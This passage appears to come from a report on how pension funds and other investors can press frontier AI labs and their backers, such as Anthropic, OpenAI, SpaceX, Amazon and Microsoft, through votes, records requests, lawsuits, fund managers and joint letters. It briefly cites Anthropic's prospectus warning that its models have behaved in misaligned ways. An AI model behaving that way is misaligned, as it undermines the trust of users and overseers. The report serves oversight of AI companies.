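| Can file with $15,000 | 19 November 2028 | 21 October 2028 |
| Can file with $2,000 | 19 November 2029 | 21 October 2029 |

Investors who held voting stock before the listing may argue that those months count too, but they would have to show what the shares were worth when there was no market for them.

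Even 2028 may be too early for a shareholder resolution at Anthropic. Shareholders must file at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If Anthropic sends its first statement on 10 April 2027, the deadline for the 2028 meeting will be 12 December 2027, and investors who bought at the listing will have about three weeks to file after they qualify. If it sends the statement before the middle of March 2027, the deadline will pass before they qualify, and they will have to wait for the 2029 meeting.

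SpaceX's new shareholders can file resolutions for a 2027 meeting only if the company holds it more than a year after the listing. If SpaceX has adopted the Texas limits, an investor that has held $1 million of stock since the listing will pass the six-month test by 21 April 2027, but it must still hold for a year to use the federal rule. If the SEC finishes rescinding that rule first, the federal filing dates will no longer apply to either company. An investor that wants to be heard in 2027 should plan to vote against directors and explain its vote in public.

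### Inspecting a company's records

A founder's votes do not decide the outcome in court. Shareholders of a Delaware company have a legal right to inspect certain company records, even if the company is private or their stock is non-voting. This right therefore covers direct shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in a fund or special-purpose vehicle would have to ask the manager to make the request. Some private companies ask investors to waive the right by contract, which is another reason to read the agreement.

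The shareholder writes to the company, stating its purpose and the records it wants, and can go to court if the company refuses or does not reply within five business days. The purpose must relate to its interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies only if the shareholder has some credible evidence of it. Reports of a dangerous incident, together with signs that the lab broke its own safety policy, might be enough, but general anxiety about AI would not be.

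Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A shareholder can now normally get formal records, such as the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received for their decisions, and questionnaires on whether directors are independent. Emails and internal test results are usually out of reach unless they went to the board. The company can also impose confidentiality terms, so a shareholder may be unable to quote the records in a public letter.

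Board papers can still be strong evidence. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders obtained company records and used them to argue that the board had never set up a proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. Pension funds for New York State public employees and for Colorado police and firefighters led the case. A Delaware judge allowed it to proceed in 2021, and it settled for $237.5 million. The shareholders had more documents than the 2025 law would normally give them, but a central part of their case was what the board did and didn't discuss.

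Minutes could show whether a lab's directors saw the evaluation results before a release, or whether they found out only afterwards that managers had weakened a safety commitment. They could not show that the model was dangerous. If the board read every report carefully and still made a bad decision, its minutes would mostly help the company.

The Boeing claim was a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. The shareholder must normally have owned stock at the time of the events, so someone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing can't bring such a suit over its earlier conduct. Texas also lets large companies require plaintiffs to own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3% of the stock. Tesla set its minimum at 3%, a stake that Sautter and Baheti calculate was worth roughly $42 billion in October 2026. If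 SpaceX does the same, hardly any outside investor will be able to sue its directors this way.

### Suing over the balancing duty

At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group, only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the company's purpose and the people it affects. A member of the public harmed by a model could sue over the harm, but not over the board's failure to balance those interests.

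Delaware also sets a minimum stake, which the plaintiffs can reach together. They must own 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million where that is less. The listing makes an enormous difference:

- At Anthropic, $2 million was about 22,500 shares at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November.
- At OpenAI, which is unlisted, 2% would cost about $25 billion at its reported target valuation of $1.25 trillion.

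A single mid-sized pension fund could therefore sue Anthropic's board, but suing OpenAI's board would take one of its largest investors or a big coalition. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold will immediately fall to $2 million.

Winning such a lawsuit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. If Anthropic's directors released a model after reading a critical evaluation and discussing it for an hour, a court would probably uphold the decision even if the judge disagreed with it. A plaintiff has a better chance if the directors never considered the people at risk or had a personal stake in the release. Even then, the law shields disinterested directors from most claims for damages, so a realistic plaintiff would seek a court order that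 the board reconsider.

Investors who want less caution could also invoke the duty. If Anthropic delayed a profitable model for a year, a shareholder could argue that its directors had given too little weight to shareholders' financial interests. The same lenient test would probably protect the board. There is very little case law on the duty, so neither kind of investor can be confident of the result.

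A suit against a lab that is a public benefit corporation is useful to a pension fund partly because the fund can make an argument that an ordinary company's shareholders can't. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder claimed that directors owed a duty to investors with diversified portfolios, who suffer when one company harms the rest of the economy. The Delaware court rejected this and held that directors serve the interests of their company's shareholders as holders of that company's stock. At a public benefit corporation, the fund could argue instead that the board had ignored the people affected by the lab's conduct, without having to show that the harm reduced the lab's profits.

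The same law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted its stated purpose and the interests of those it affects. An investor can compare that report with the lab's safety record, and any discrepancy would give the investor a concrete reason to request board minutes.

### SpaceX's limits on lawsuits

Investors who lose money because a company misled them usually sue together in a class action, which makes small claims worth bringing. For decades the SEC discouraged companies from blocking such suits when they went public, but it reversed that policy on 17 September 2025. SpaceX used the change to adopt terms that prohibit class actions and send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. In arbitration,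 a private decision-maker settles the claim instead of a court, usually without a public hearing.

A year later, SpaceX was still the only company to have included such terms, out of more than 330 listings that the opinion column in Chief Investment Officer counts over that year. The column argues against the terms and cites the count as evidence that companies consider them bad for business. State law may be part of the reason, since Delaware amended its statute in 2025 and lawyers generally read the change as forbidding mandatory arbitration of shareholders' claims.

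Lawyers told Law360 that investors will certainly challenge SpaceX's terms in court, and that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Most people who lost $5,000 will never file, because they can't afford to bring their own claim as a large pension fund that lost $50 million can.

A successful claim could prove that SpaceX made a false statement about Grok's safety, that the falsehood mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Evidence in open court might include internal messages that investors could not get by inspecting board records. Arbitration may keep both that evidence and the result from the public and from other shareholders with the same complaint.

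Securities law punishes deception, not recklessness, so neither a court nor an arbitrator would decide in such a case whether a lab took an acceptable risk. A lab that discloses a risk and then takes it may have misled nobody. Vonk notes that the list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus opens with a warning that the company's models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again. That warning is useful to investors, but it makes it hard for them to claim later that Anthropic hid the problem. They would do better to look for a specific false statement of fact, such as a claim that the company had completed a test before release.

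## Pressing fund managers and the labs' listed shareholders

Only a lab's shareholders can vote, file resolutions or bring most kinds of shareholder lawsuit, and many asset owners with money in a lab hold no shares in it themselves. A pension fund that invested in a venture fund holding OpenAI stock can press that fund's manager, and one that owns shares in Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, can press Amazon's board. Both are easier to reach than the lab, but they have to be willing to pass the request on, and the lab needs some reason to listen.

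### What a limited partner can ask for

A limited partner has most influence before it commits its money. Once it signs, it must pay the promised sum whenever the general partner calls for it, and it typically can't withdraw for about ten years. The Institutional Investors Group on Climate Change (IIGCC), an investor network, sorts private-market investors into "influence bands" by how directly they can affect a company. In Net Zero Investor's *IIGCC's Mahesh Roy*, its programme director explained that a limited partner who joins at a fund's launch has more influence than one who buys a place in it later. The later buyer inherits terms that others negotiated.

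Limited partners usually get special terms through a side letter, a contract with the general partner that adds to the fund's standard agreement. If the fund is likely to buy into AI labs, a pension fund could ask for:

- a yearly account of what the general partner asked each lab to do and how the lab answered
- prompt notice of any serious incident at a lab
- notice before the general partner votes on a change to a lab's charter or share classes
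- the right to sit out an investment in a particular lab

The general partner may owe the lab confidentiality, so the first request covers the manager's own conduct, not the lab's documents. Even ordinary sustainability data is scarce for private companies. PRI and the consultancy Redington wrote a guide to private debt after interviews and surveys of more than 120 market participants. They concluded that the data had improved but remained limited, IPE reported. Safety evaluations will be harder to get than carbon figures, which investors have requested for years.

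After signing, a large limited partner may have a seat on the fund's advisory committee, which the general partner consults on matters such as valuations and conflicts of interest. The committee normally has no say over which companies the fund buys. Limited partners risk only the money they put in, and in exchange they let the general partner run the fund. Delaware law lets them give advice and sit on committees without losing that protection, but lawyers would worry about a member who tried to direct the fund's dealings with a lab.

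The committee does have power when the general partner needs its consent. Managers sometimes sell a prized holding from an old fund to a new one they also run, so they can keep it longer. This puts them on both sides of the sale, so they usually ask the committee to approve the conflict. A stake in a fast-growing lab is an obvious candidate for this, and before agreeing, members could ask for a commitment to report on the lab's safety.

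The next opportunity comes when the manager raises another fund, often within two to four years. New investors want to know whether existing ones are reinvesting, so if a well-known pension fund refuses, the manager also risks losing money from other investors.

### Escalating against the manager

An owner can't fairly penalise a manager for missing an expectation it never stated. PRI's *Stewardship for Sustainability Evaluation Tool*, published in 2023, gives owners a way to state one. It sorts managers' practice into three tiers. For their dealings with companies, the tiers work roughly as follows:

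- **Developing:** the manager has a public policy on how it engages and escalates, and tells companies what it expects.
- **Intermediate:** it gives its priority companies dated milestones and reviews their progress at least once a year.
- **Advanced:** some of those companies have made progress that it helped bring about. If one misses a milestone, the manager escalates within a year or explains why it didn't.

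PRI had in mind subjects such as climate change and human rights, but it invites owners to put in their own priorities. For a lab, the owner would ask which milestone the manager set, when the lab was due to meet it, and what the manager did when the date passed. The owner could also replace the one-year grace period with a limit tied to the lab's next major release.

PRI suggests that owners can work with a manager to improve weak stewardship rather than reject the manager, using a timescale, milestones and an escalation strategy much as they would with a company. The FRC asks owners who report under Principle 5 of the 2026 Code to describe how they held a disappointing manager to account, and whether they have resolved the matter or are still reviewing it. This request covers limited partners and funds of funds, which invest in other funds, but the FRC prescribes no steps.

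A sensible first step is a letter that identifies the missed expectation and sets a date for meeting it. If the manager misses the date, the owner can put it on a watch list, which is a formal record that the mandate is under review. This can hurt the manager because the consultants who advise the owner also advise other pension funds. After that, the owner's options depend on the kind of contract it has with the manager.

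| | Separate account for one client | Pooled fund of listed shares | Private fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set instructions on AI | In the contract, at any renewal | Rarely possible | In a side letter, before committing |
| Take over the voting | Usually possible | Only if the manager offers it | No |
| Renegotiate fees | Yes | Rarely, unless the client is very large | For the next fund |
| Leave | Often within weeks | Sell the units | Sell to another investor, usually with the manager's consent |

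The FRC recommends that owners settle preferred engagement methods and issues for escalation when they tender a mandate. PRI concedes that owners have limited influence over a manager's stewardship in pooled funds, and advises them to check how well a manager's approach matches their own before appointing it. This is also good advice for private funds, where an owner cannot replace a manager it chose badly.

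This pressure is weak against the most successful venture managers, because they already turn investors away. A pension fund that declines to join the next fund may lose its place to a less demanding investor. Threatening to stay out works better on a manager that struggles to raise money, but that manager is less likely to have got into a good lab's funding round.

The owner should also distinguish a manager that never asked from one that asked and failed. Many venture funds hold a fraction of 1% of a lab and have no director on its board. Roy similarly writes that a general partner that can appoint most of a company's directors has far more influence than one with few seats or none. The owner could reasonably drop a manager for ignoring its request, but not because OpenAI refused a small shareholder.

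#### When there is no route

Suppose a pension fund owns 2% of a fund of funds, which owns 3% of a venture fund, which owns 0.5% of OpenAI. At OpenAI's reported target valuation of $1.25 trillion, the pension fund's interest is worth $3.75 million. To get a question to the lab, the pension fund must persuade the fund of funds to press the venture manager, and the venture manager to press OpenAI. Each has other clients who may not care about the question, and neither owes the pension fund any help beyond what it agreed to by contract.

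A special-purpose vehicle can give an investor even less leverage. Its organiser may have set it up for a single purchase, with no advisory committee and no plan to raise another fund, so the investor has no forum for raising concerns and no future commitment to withhold. If the vehicle bought its stake through another vehicle, the organiser may have no relationship with the lab either. Such an investor can ask its immediate manager for information or try to sell, but it has no realistic way to press the lab. The FRC accepts that owners differ in how far they can direct their managers and encourages them to explain this. An honest report would say that the investor has money in the lab but no influence over it.

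### AI resolutions at the labs' backers

Pension funds have better-defined rights at the listed companies that own or supply the labs. Outside shareholders can win a vote at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where every share has one vote and no holder has a majority, but not at Alphabet, where the founders outvote everyone else. Fund managers cast many of the outside votes, which gives pension funds another reason to press their managers. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which run the largest index funds, had pulled back from supporting climate resolutions, including the kind that now target AI data centres.

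These are the main AI resolutions that had a named filer:

| Request | Company | Filed by | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the risks of misusing outside data to train AI | Microsoft | National Legal and Policy Center | 36% in 2024; 13.4% in 2025 |
| The same | Alphabet | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.3% in 2025; 12.2% in 2026 |
| Report on meeting climate targets while building AI data centres | Amazon | A group including As You Sow and Mercy Investment Services (2026) | 20.1% in 2025; 18.4% in 2026 |
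| The same | Alphabet | Trillium (2026) | 8.2% in 2025; 7.3% in 2026 |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% in 2026 |
| Put oversight of AI in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet | SHARE, Parnassus and PFA Pension | 3.7% in 2026 |
| Report on water use in AI development | Alphabet | Inspire Investing | 1.5% in 2026 |

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports the Alphabet results and estimates the independent vote by assuming that all the ten-vote shares backed the board. By that estimate, the training-data request won 37.6% of the independent vote, the misinformation report 28.6% and the audit committee proposal 11.5%. A request for one vote per share won about 96%. Alphabet's outside shareholders were therefore quite willing to oppose the founders, but most of them didn't support these AI resolutions.

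Support has also been falling. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, put average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Part of the decline probably reflects what the filers asked for. A 2026 proposal for an AI council representing Amazon's workers won 0.001%, which lowered the average, while repeat requests at Alphabet and Amazon lost only a point or two. At Microsoft, however, support for much the same request fell by nearly two thirds in a year.

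Glass Lewis found that shareholders preferred requests for information to requests to reorganise the board. The filers' politics seem to matter less than one might expect. At Alphabet, a training-data resolution from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative campaign group, won more support than the AI resolutions from the church and labour investors. But a resolution on censorship by generative AI won only 0.69% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2025, according to Microsoft's final count.

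#### What the companies did next

Microsoft has made the largest concession, though not on training data. In 2026, NLPC asked it to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals whatever the SEC does to the federal rule. In September, Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that the company had agreed. Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes this as a settlement and notes that NLPC has filed the same request at Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing. NLPC's request preserved a way for investors to raise OpenAI at Microsoft's 2027 meeting.

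Two resolutions on human rights won the strongest support at Microsoft's December 2025 meeting. One, for a report on its data centres in countries with poor human rights records, won 27.5% of the vote. The other, on how well Microsoft checks whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services, won 26.3%. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire linked both results to a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology.

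Microsoft published a summary of its review of that use in June 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement for the filers, criticizes the summary for omitting the method and specific findings and setting no deadlines. The second resolution returns to the ballot on 8 December 2026. Its 56 filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the previous year's 60 filers. That is still a tiny part of the company, but the statement notes that 56% of non-insider votes at the data company Palantir recently supported a similar request.

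Amazon became less accommodating. In May 2025, its shareholders rejected all eight outside proposals, including one for stronger board oversight of AI and human rights, GeekWire reported. PRI's database entry, *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*, records 10.79% support for the training-data request that year. In 2026, when the SEC's staff no longer ruled on most exclusions, Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals. None of them reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis. The year before, it had tried to exclude twelve, and four of those still went to a vote.

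Investors responded by escalating. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* carries a call to vote against Stonesifer, a director since 1997, at the May 2026 meeting. The campaigners held the board's nominating and governance committee mainly responsible for the missing proposals. This is a sound use of a director vote, because a company can't keep its own directors off the ballot as it can a resolution.

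At Alphabet, investors and the board disagree about whether anything improved. The board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on the audit committee's charter. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that engages with companies for institutional investors, pointed out that the board had removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's duties that same month. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the new committee as the only case in which a proposal changed what the company did. That is generous, since SHARE was partly complaining about what the board did that October.

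The training-data campaign may now be stalled. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects the resolution to qualify again in 2027, but its 12.2% support is below the SEC's 15% minimum for a second vote. The 13.4% result at Microsoft is also below that minimum.

Glass Lewis' examples of companies that faced AI resolutions include neither Nvidia nor SoftBank. Investors would find it difficult to start with SoftBank, the Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Shareholder proposals in Japan are usually amendments to a company's articles, which need two thirds of the votes, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, owns roughly a third of the stock.

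### The company's own AI and the lab it funds

Nearly all these resolutions concern what Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet does itself. A report on Amazon's data centres may cover buildings in which Anthropic trains its models, but it won't reveal how Anthropic tests those models. Alphabet is a partial exception because it owns Google DeepMind, so a resolution on Alphabet's AI is a resolution on a frontier lab. None of the 2026 proposals dealt with Alphabet's stake in Anthropic.

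The National Legal and Policy Center's (NLPC) resolution at Microsoft came closest to a request about a funded lab. NLPC's *The case to vote FOR Proposal 7 on the 2025 Proxy Ballot* cited allegations that OpenAI had collected personal and copyrighted data without permission. According to NLPC, Microsoft had responded in 2024 that OpenAI was a separate organisation and that Microsoft could not be blamed for its practices. NLPC took that year's 36% support as proof that shareholders did not believe this defence. It added that Microsoft could not use the defence again because it was now building its own advanced models. Support later fell to 13.4%, which casts doubt on NLPC's interpretation of the 2024 vote, although shareholders may have had other reasons to change their votes.

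A better resolution would address something the backer controls. Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, so shareholders could ask it to report what safety evidence it requires before offering a new model. Amazon could not reply that this is Anthropic's business. If Amazon then began to require an outside evaluation, Anthropic would have to provide one or lose sales through Amazon's cloud. Shareholders could ask Microsoft the same question about OpenAI's models.

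### Whether the pressure reaches the lab

This works only if shareholders persuade the backer and the backer then persuades the lab. Listed companies granted about 13% of environmental and social requests in the study that Karakaş summarised. If Amazon granted requests at the same rate, and Anthropic then agreed to half of what Amazon asked, about one request in fifteen would succeed. The figure of half is a guess and is probably too high.

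Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, so their leverage comes from money and computing. The money matters less than it did. Before the listing, Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion on certain conditions, but Zinner reports that it met half of that by buying shares, which leaves up to $10 billion. The chip designer AMD has up to $2.5 billion left to invest as Anthropic deploys its chips. These remaining commitments total up to $12.5 billion, about a tenth of the $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the listing and the private sale.

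Computing is harder to replace, and a lab that lost much of its supply would have to slow down. But a supplier can't break a contract because a pension fund objects to a product release. Amazon or Google could ask for a safety clause when negotiating the next agreement, and that is the best time for their shareholders to raise it. The lab, though, is one of their biggest customers and could take future orders to a rival.

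Microsoft used this sort of leverage at OpenAI in November 2023, when it offered jobs to the staff. It acted in its own interest, not in response to a shareholder resolution. Its position has since weakened. NLPC notes that Microsoft gave up its special seat on OpenAI's board after regulators raised antitrust concerns, and OpenAI now also buys computing from other companies.

The antitrust problem also limits what shareholders should request. Microsoft and Alphabet compete with the labs they partly own. If Google pressed Anthropic to delay a model, a regulator could reasonably suspect Google of protecting its own model, Gemini. A request to publish an evaluation is much less likely to raise that suspicion.

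#### The backers profit from speed

Critics can object that this approach relies on the wrong companies for help. Nvidia sells more chips when labs train bigger models sooner. Amazon and Google gain from Anthropic's growth as both shareholders and suppliers, and much of SoftBank's future depends on OpenAI. Their directors serve their own shareholders, most of whom bought the stock expecting AI to grow quickly, so these boards have little incentive to slow a lab down.

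One reply is that the backers would share the cost of a serious failure. Amazon and Microsoft sell the labs' models to banks, hospitals and governments, and these customers might leave if a model caused a disaster. That gives the backers a reason to want reliable products, but a weaker reason to care about harm to people who aren't their customers.

Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military somewhat supports a more modest reply. After press reports and protests, Microsoft investigated, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data in its cloud, and in September 2025 stopped providing it with some services. A profitable company will sometimes restrain a customer when the evidence is public and the cost is small. OpenAI is also a Microsoft cloud customer, but it is far more valuable to Microsoft, which also owns part of it.

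The objection is therefore strong against a request to delay a model and much weaker against a request for evidence. Publishing an evaluation costs Amazon almost nothing and may help it sell to cautious buyers. Nvidia is the hardest company to persuade, even to ask for evidence, because it sells to nearly every lab and has little to gain from making one of them more careful. Its shareholders would first have to show why a chip supplier should ask for safety tests at all.

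## Public statements and joint action by investors

A pension fund that has no vote at a lab, and has failed to persuade its fund manager or a backer such as Amazon, can still publish its request and ask other investors to sign. Investors can do this with any kind of stake, or with none. But a lab can ignore a public statement as easily as a private letter unless someone the lab depends on acts in response.

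### How publicity puts pressure on a lab

An investor's public letter to a frontier lab often matters most to the lab's own staff. Skilled researchers can find another job quickly, and OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 after nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. Employees who already share a pension fund's concern can cite its letter when they argue with managers, though the letter won't cause a walkout. Customers can also apply pressure. If a letter identifies a missing safety test, the people who assess suppliers for a bank that buys access to the model can ask about the test before the bank renews its contract.

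Regulators have powers that investors lack. The SEC can question a company about its prospectus before it sells shares, and a state attorney general can demand internal documents. Other investors may change their votes, hold back money or learn that others share their concerns. A founder who wants a reputation for responsibility may concede something small to end the embarrassment, though one who enjoys public fights may resist instead.

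An investor that applies this pressure mainly risks losing access. Executives who used to discuss problems with it may stop, and a private lab may leave it out of the next funding round. A statement that damages the lab's business also damages the investor's stake. The people who draft the statement take a personal risk too. *NYC Pensions Boss Says SpaceX's Disregard for Shareholders Has 'No Precedent'* (Raimonde, Schwartzkopff and Marsh, 2026) quotes a former sustainability manager who thought advisers might be sending a "career-ending memo" if they told their investment chiefs to avoid SpaceX.

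An investor in a private lab must also check what its contracts let it publish. Agreements that give investors financial accounts or forecasts usually forbid them to disclose the contents, and some bar an investor from using the lab's name in public or revealing its stake. A limited partner may need its general partner's consent before it names a lab in the fund's portfolio. The investor can normally still discuss published facts, such as a lab's missed deadline for a risk report. SEC rules also prohibit anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, but this protection doesn't cover press releases.

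### How investors organise joint action

A group of investors usually begins by choosing a lead, often the investor with the largest stake or the best contacts at the company. The lead drafts letters, arranges meetings and records what the company promises. The others let the lead cite their names and the size of their assets, and a few may attend meetings.

If six funds want an outside evaluator to test OpenAI's next model, a fund that already knows the company could lead the effort, and one with technical staff could draft the terms of the test. Before they approach OpenAI, the six should agree on the exact request, the deadline and who may speak to the press. Each should also keep the right to go further alone, because otherwise the most cautious fund will limit what the others can do. They also need legal advice, since competition law and the rules on shareholders acting together can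 restrict agreements to vote, buy or sell as a group.

In *Coordinated Engagements* (2021), Dimson, Karakaş and Li examined about 30 joint campaigns that PRI coordinated between 2007 and 2017. More than 200 investors took part and approached nearly 1,000 listed companies worldwide about environmental and social issues. They found that campaigns were more likely to succeed when a lead investor had the support of other investors, when the lead came from the company's own country, and when the group was large and influential. The companies' performance improved afterwards.

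Some of the advantage may come from funds being more willing to lead campaigns they expect to succeed. Even so, the finding suggests that an investor group should ask an American fund to lead at an American lab, with foreign funds in support. It is weaker evidence of whether the lab will agree, since shareholders could outvote the boards of many companies in the study.

### The letters to SpaceX

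Before SpaceX listed in June 2026, investors tried nearly every form of public and joint pressure available to them. SpaceX had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 April, and press reports soon described the control Elon Musk would have.

On 13 May, the heads of three public pension systems that together manage more than $1 trillion wrote to Musk and two other executives. The signatories were Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller; Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller; and Marcie Frost, chief executive of CalPERS, the fund for California's public employees. *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026) made six requests and asked for a meeting. Levine later said that SpaceX never replied.

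SpaceX published its prospectus a week after the letter and amended it on 3 June. On 9 June, the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other asset owners with about $5.2 trillion in assets, wrote to Musk and the board. Its letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), describes the amended terms in enough detail to compare them with the May requests.

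| Request of 13 May | SpaceX's terms on 3 June |
|---|---|
| One vote per share, or an end to the extra votes within seven years | Ten votes for each Class B share, with no time limit |
| No need for the chief executive's consent to his own removal | Only Class B holders can remove Musk, and he controls that class |
| A mostly independent board, independent committees, and a separate chair and chief executive | SpaceX plans to use exemptions from the independence rules, and Musk holds both posts |
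| No mandatory arbitration | Kept |
| No 3% minimum stake for suing directors on the company's behalf | Adopted |
| Approval by independent directors and outside shareholders for deals with Musk's other companies | The Council was still asking for independent review |

SpaceX therefore refused at least five of the six. The Council also objected to a term that the May letter had not mentioned, which lets Class B holders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Musk could sell most of his stock and still control the board, so in this respect his position is closer to that of Anthropic's founders than to Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta.

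Sixteen investors co-signed the Council's letter. DiNapoli and Levine signed again, and officials from Illinois, Maryland, Oregon, Connecticut, Washington and Colorado joined them. CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, also signed, as did two British institutions, the railway workers' fund Railpen and Impax Asset Management. CalPERS did not sign this time. Maryland's Comptroller, Brooke Lierman, called the concentration of control in one person "a red flag" in her office's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026).

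#### The lock-up

The Council raised a more technical problem that could matter if SpaceX misled investors about xAI. US law gives buyers a strong claim if a prospectus contains an important false statement, but they must show that they bought shares issued under that prospectus. They can do this easily while insiders are barred from selling older shares, normally for 180 days. Once the older shares reach the market, buyers can almost never prove which kind they bought.

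SpaceX let many insiders sell much sooner. They could sell up to 20% of their restricted shares just after the company's second-quarter results, and another 7% on each of five dates between the 70th and 135th days. Musk's shares stayed locked for 366 days. A pension fund that waited a few months to see how the stock performed might therefore have lost its best claim by the time it bought shares.

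#### Appeals to the SEC and the index providers

Other critics appealed to the SEC. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the agency on 6 May. It asked the SEC to check SpaceX's accounts, its dealings with Musk's other companies and its auditor's independence, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group* (2026). Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance* reported that SOC also warned prospective buyers about SpaceX's valuation and governance. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC on 10 June to postpone the listing, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026).

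That same day, DiNapoli, Levine and their counterparts in Illinois and Maryland wrote to FTSE Russell, whose indexes many pension funds track (Pensions Age, 2026). They urged it to reconsider its plan to admit SpaceX after five trading days. Nasdaq planned to admit the company after 15 trading days, while Standard & Poor's had kept its rule that a company must first trade for 12 months. An index fund has to buy a company soon after it joins the index, and Pensions Expert quotes the officials' complaint that index funds would "bear the cost of any resulting mispricing".

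This was the most astute of the letters. The May signatories had told Musk that once SpaceX joined the main indexes, they would become shareholders whether they liked its terms or not. They meant this as a reason to treat them fairly, but they were also telling SpaceX that it could count on their money. Delaying index entry would have postponed those automatic purchases, at least until the price had settled.

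### What the protest achieved

SpaceX listed on 12 June at $135 a share, with Musk's control and the limits on lawsuits in place. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform complained about this the same day in *A New Way to Transfer Wealth from Working People to Billionaires* (2026). The protest had not reduced demand enough to matter. Schwartzkopff reported in *SpaceX Treated as ‘Simply Too Risky’ for Funds With Governance Mandates* (2026) that the $75 billion offering was more than four times oversubscribed, which implies orders of over $300 billion. The Danish fund AkademikerPension and a few others refused to buy, but SpaceX could easily replace them.

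At least one signatory of both letters to SpaceX became a shareholder within weeks. On 30 June, New York State's fund held 536,040 SpaceX shares worth $91.6 million, according to *NEW YORK STATE COMMON RETIREMENT FUND* on the data site Equibles. That was about 0.1% of the fund's listed US shares and roughly 0.004% of SpaceX. The fund's holdings closely resemble the Russell 1000 index, so it probably bought the stock because the index included it.

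Before the listing, Levine said New York City would find it "very complicated" to stay out because its pension funds, with about $300 billion, had excluded whole industries but never a single company. He planned to press for better governance as a shareholder instead. An investor who bought on the day of the listing, 12 June 2026, will meet the federal one-year holding period for filing a shareholder resolution on 12 June 2027. Levine can vote against directors before then.

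Buying the stock was consistent with the signatories' protest, since they had predicted that they would own it and a shareholder has more reason than an outsider to ask for better terms. But SpaceX could discount their protest from the start. Larger holders had even less reason to join in, and neither Ontario Teachers' nor Norway's sovereign wealth fund signed the letters. Ontario Teachers' had invested through its venture arm in 2019 and held about $8.7 billion of SpaceX stock at the end of June, while the Norwegian fund held about $1.2 billion, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *A US$60 million stake in SpaceX balloons to US$2 billion*.

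Some in finance think the protesters were wrong as well as ineffective. Aniket Shah, who runs sustainability strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, questioned whether there is only one form of good governance. In Fortune's *Jefferies analyst calls out ‘simple-minded’ criticism of SpaceX’s governance* (2026), Shah argued that investors who stay away risk missing long-term gains. By early August the shares had fallen about 20% since the listing, but Shah saw no link to governance. Shah is probably right about the price, since technology stocks had fallen generally. But his point about the price doesn't address the signatories' main complaint, that shareholders could do nothing if Musk made a serious mistake.

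#### What nobody asked about Grok

None of the six requests in May concerned AI. Levine and his co-signatories mentioned xAI as a company that SpaceX had bought from its own chief executive without an independent review, and as another demand on Musk's time. They could have asked about the sexual images that people made with Grok without the subjects' consent, which California's attorney general had begun investigating in January. xAI later added some restrictions.

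SOC came closest to the subject on 16 June, four days after the listing. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SOC told the SEC SpaceX had failed to mention the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger. SOC owned no SpaceX stock, but it didn't need any to write to a regulator. However, its complaint was about what SpaceX had told investors, and would have applied equally if SpaceX had failed to mention the loss of rocket engineers.

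Pension funds could agree on governance quickly because they already had a shared position. The Council adopted its policy of one vote per share when it was founded in 1985. Funds have no comparable policy on how a lab should test a model, and they could hardly have negotiated one in the three weeks between SpaceX's public filing and its listing. Investors who want to raise AI safety before the next listing will have to agree much earlier on what to ask for.

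### Anthropic's filing

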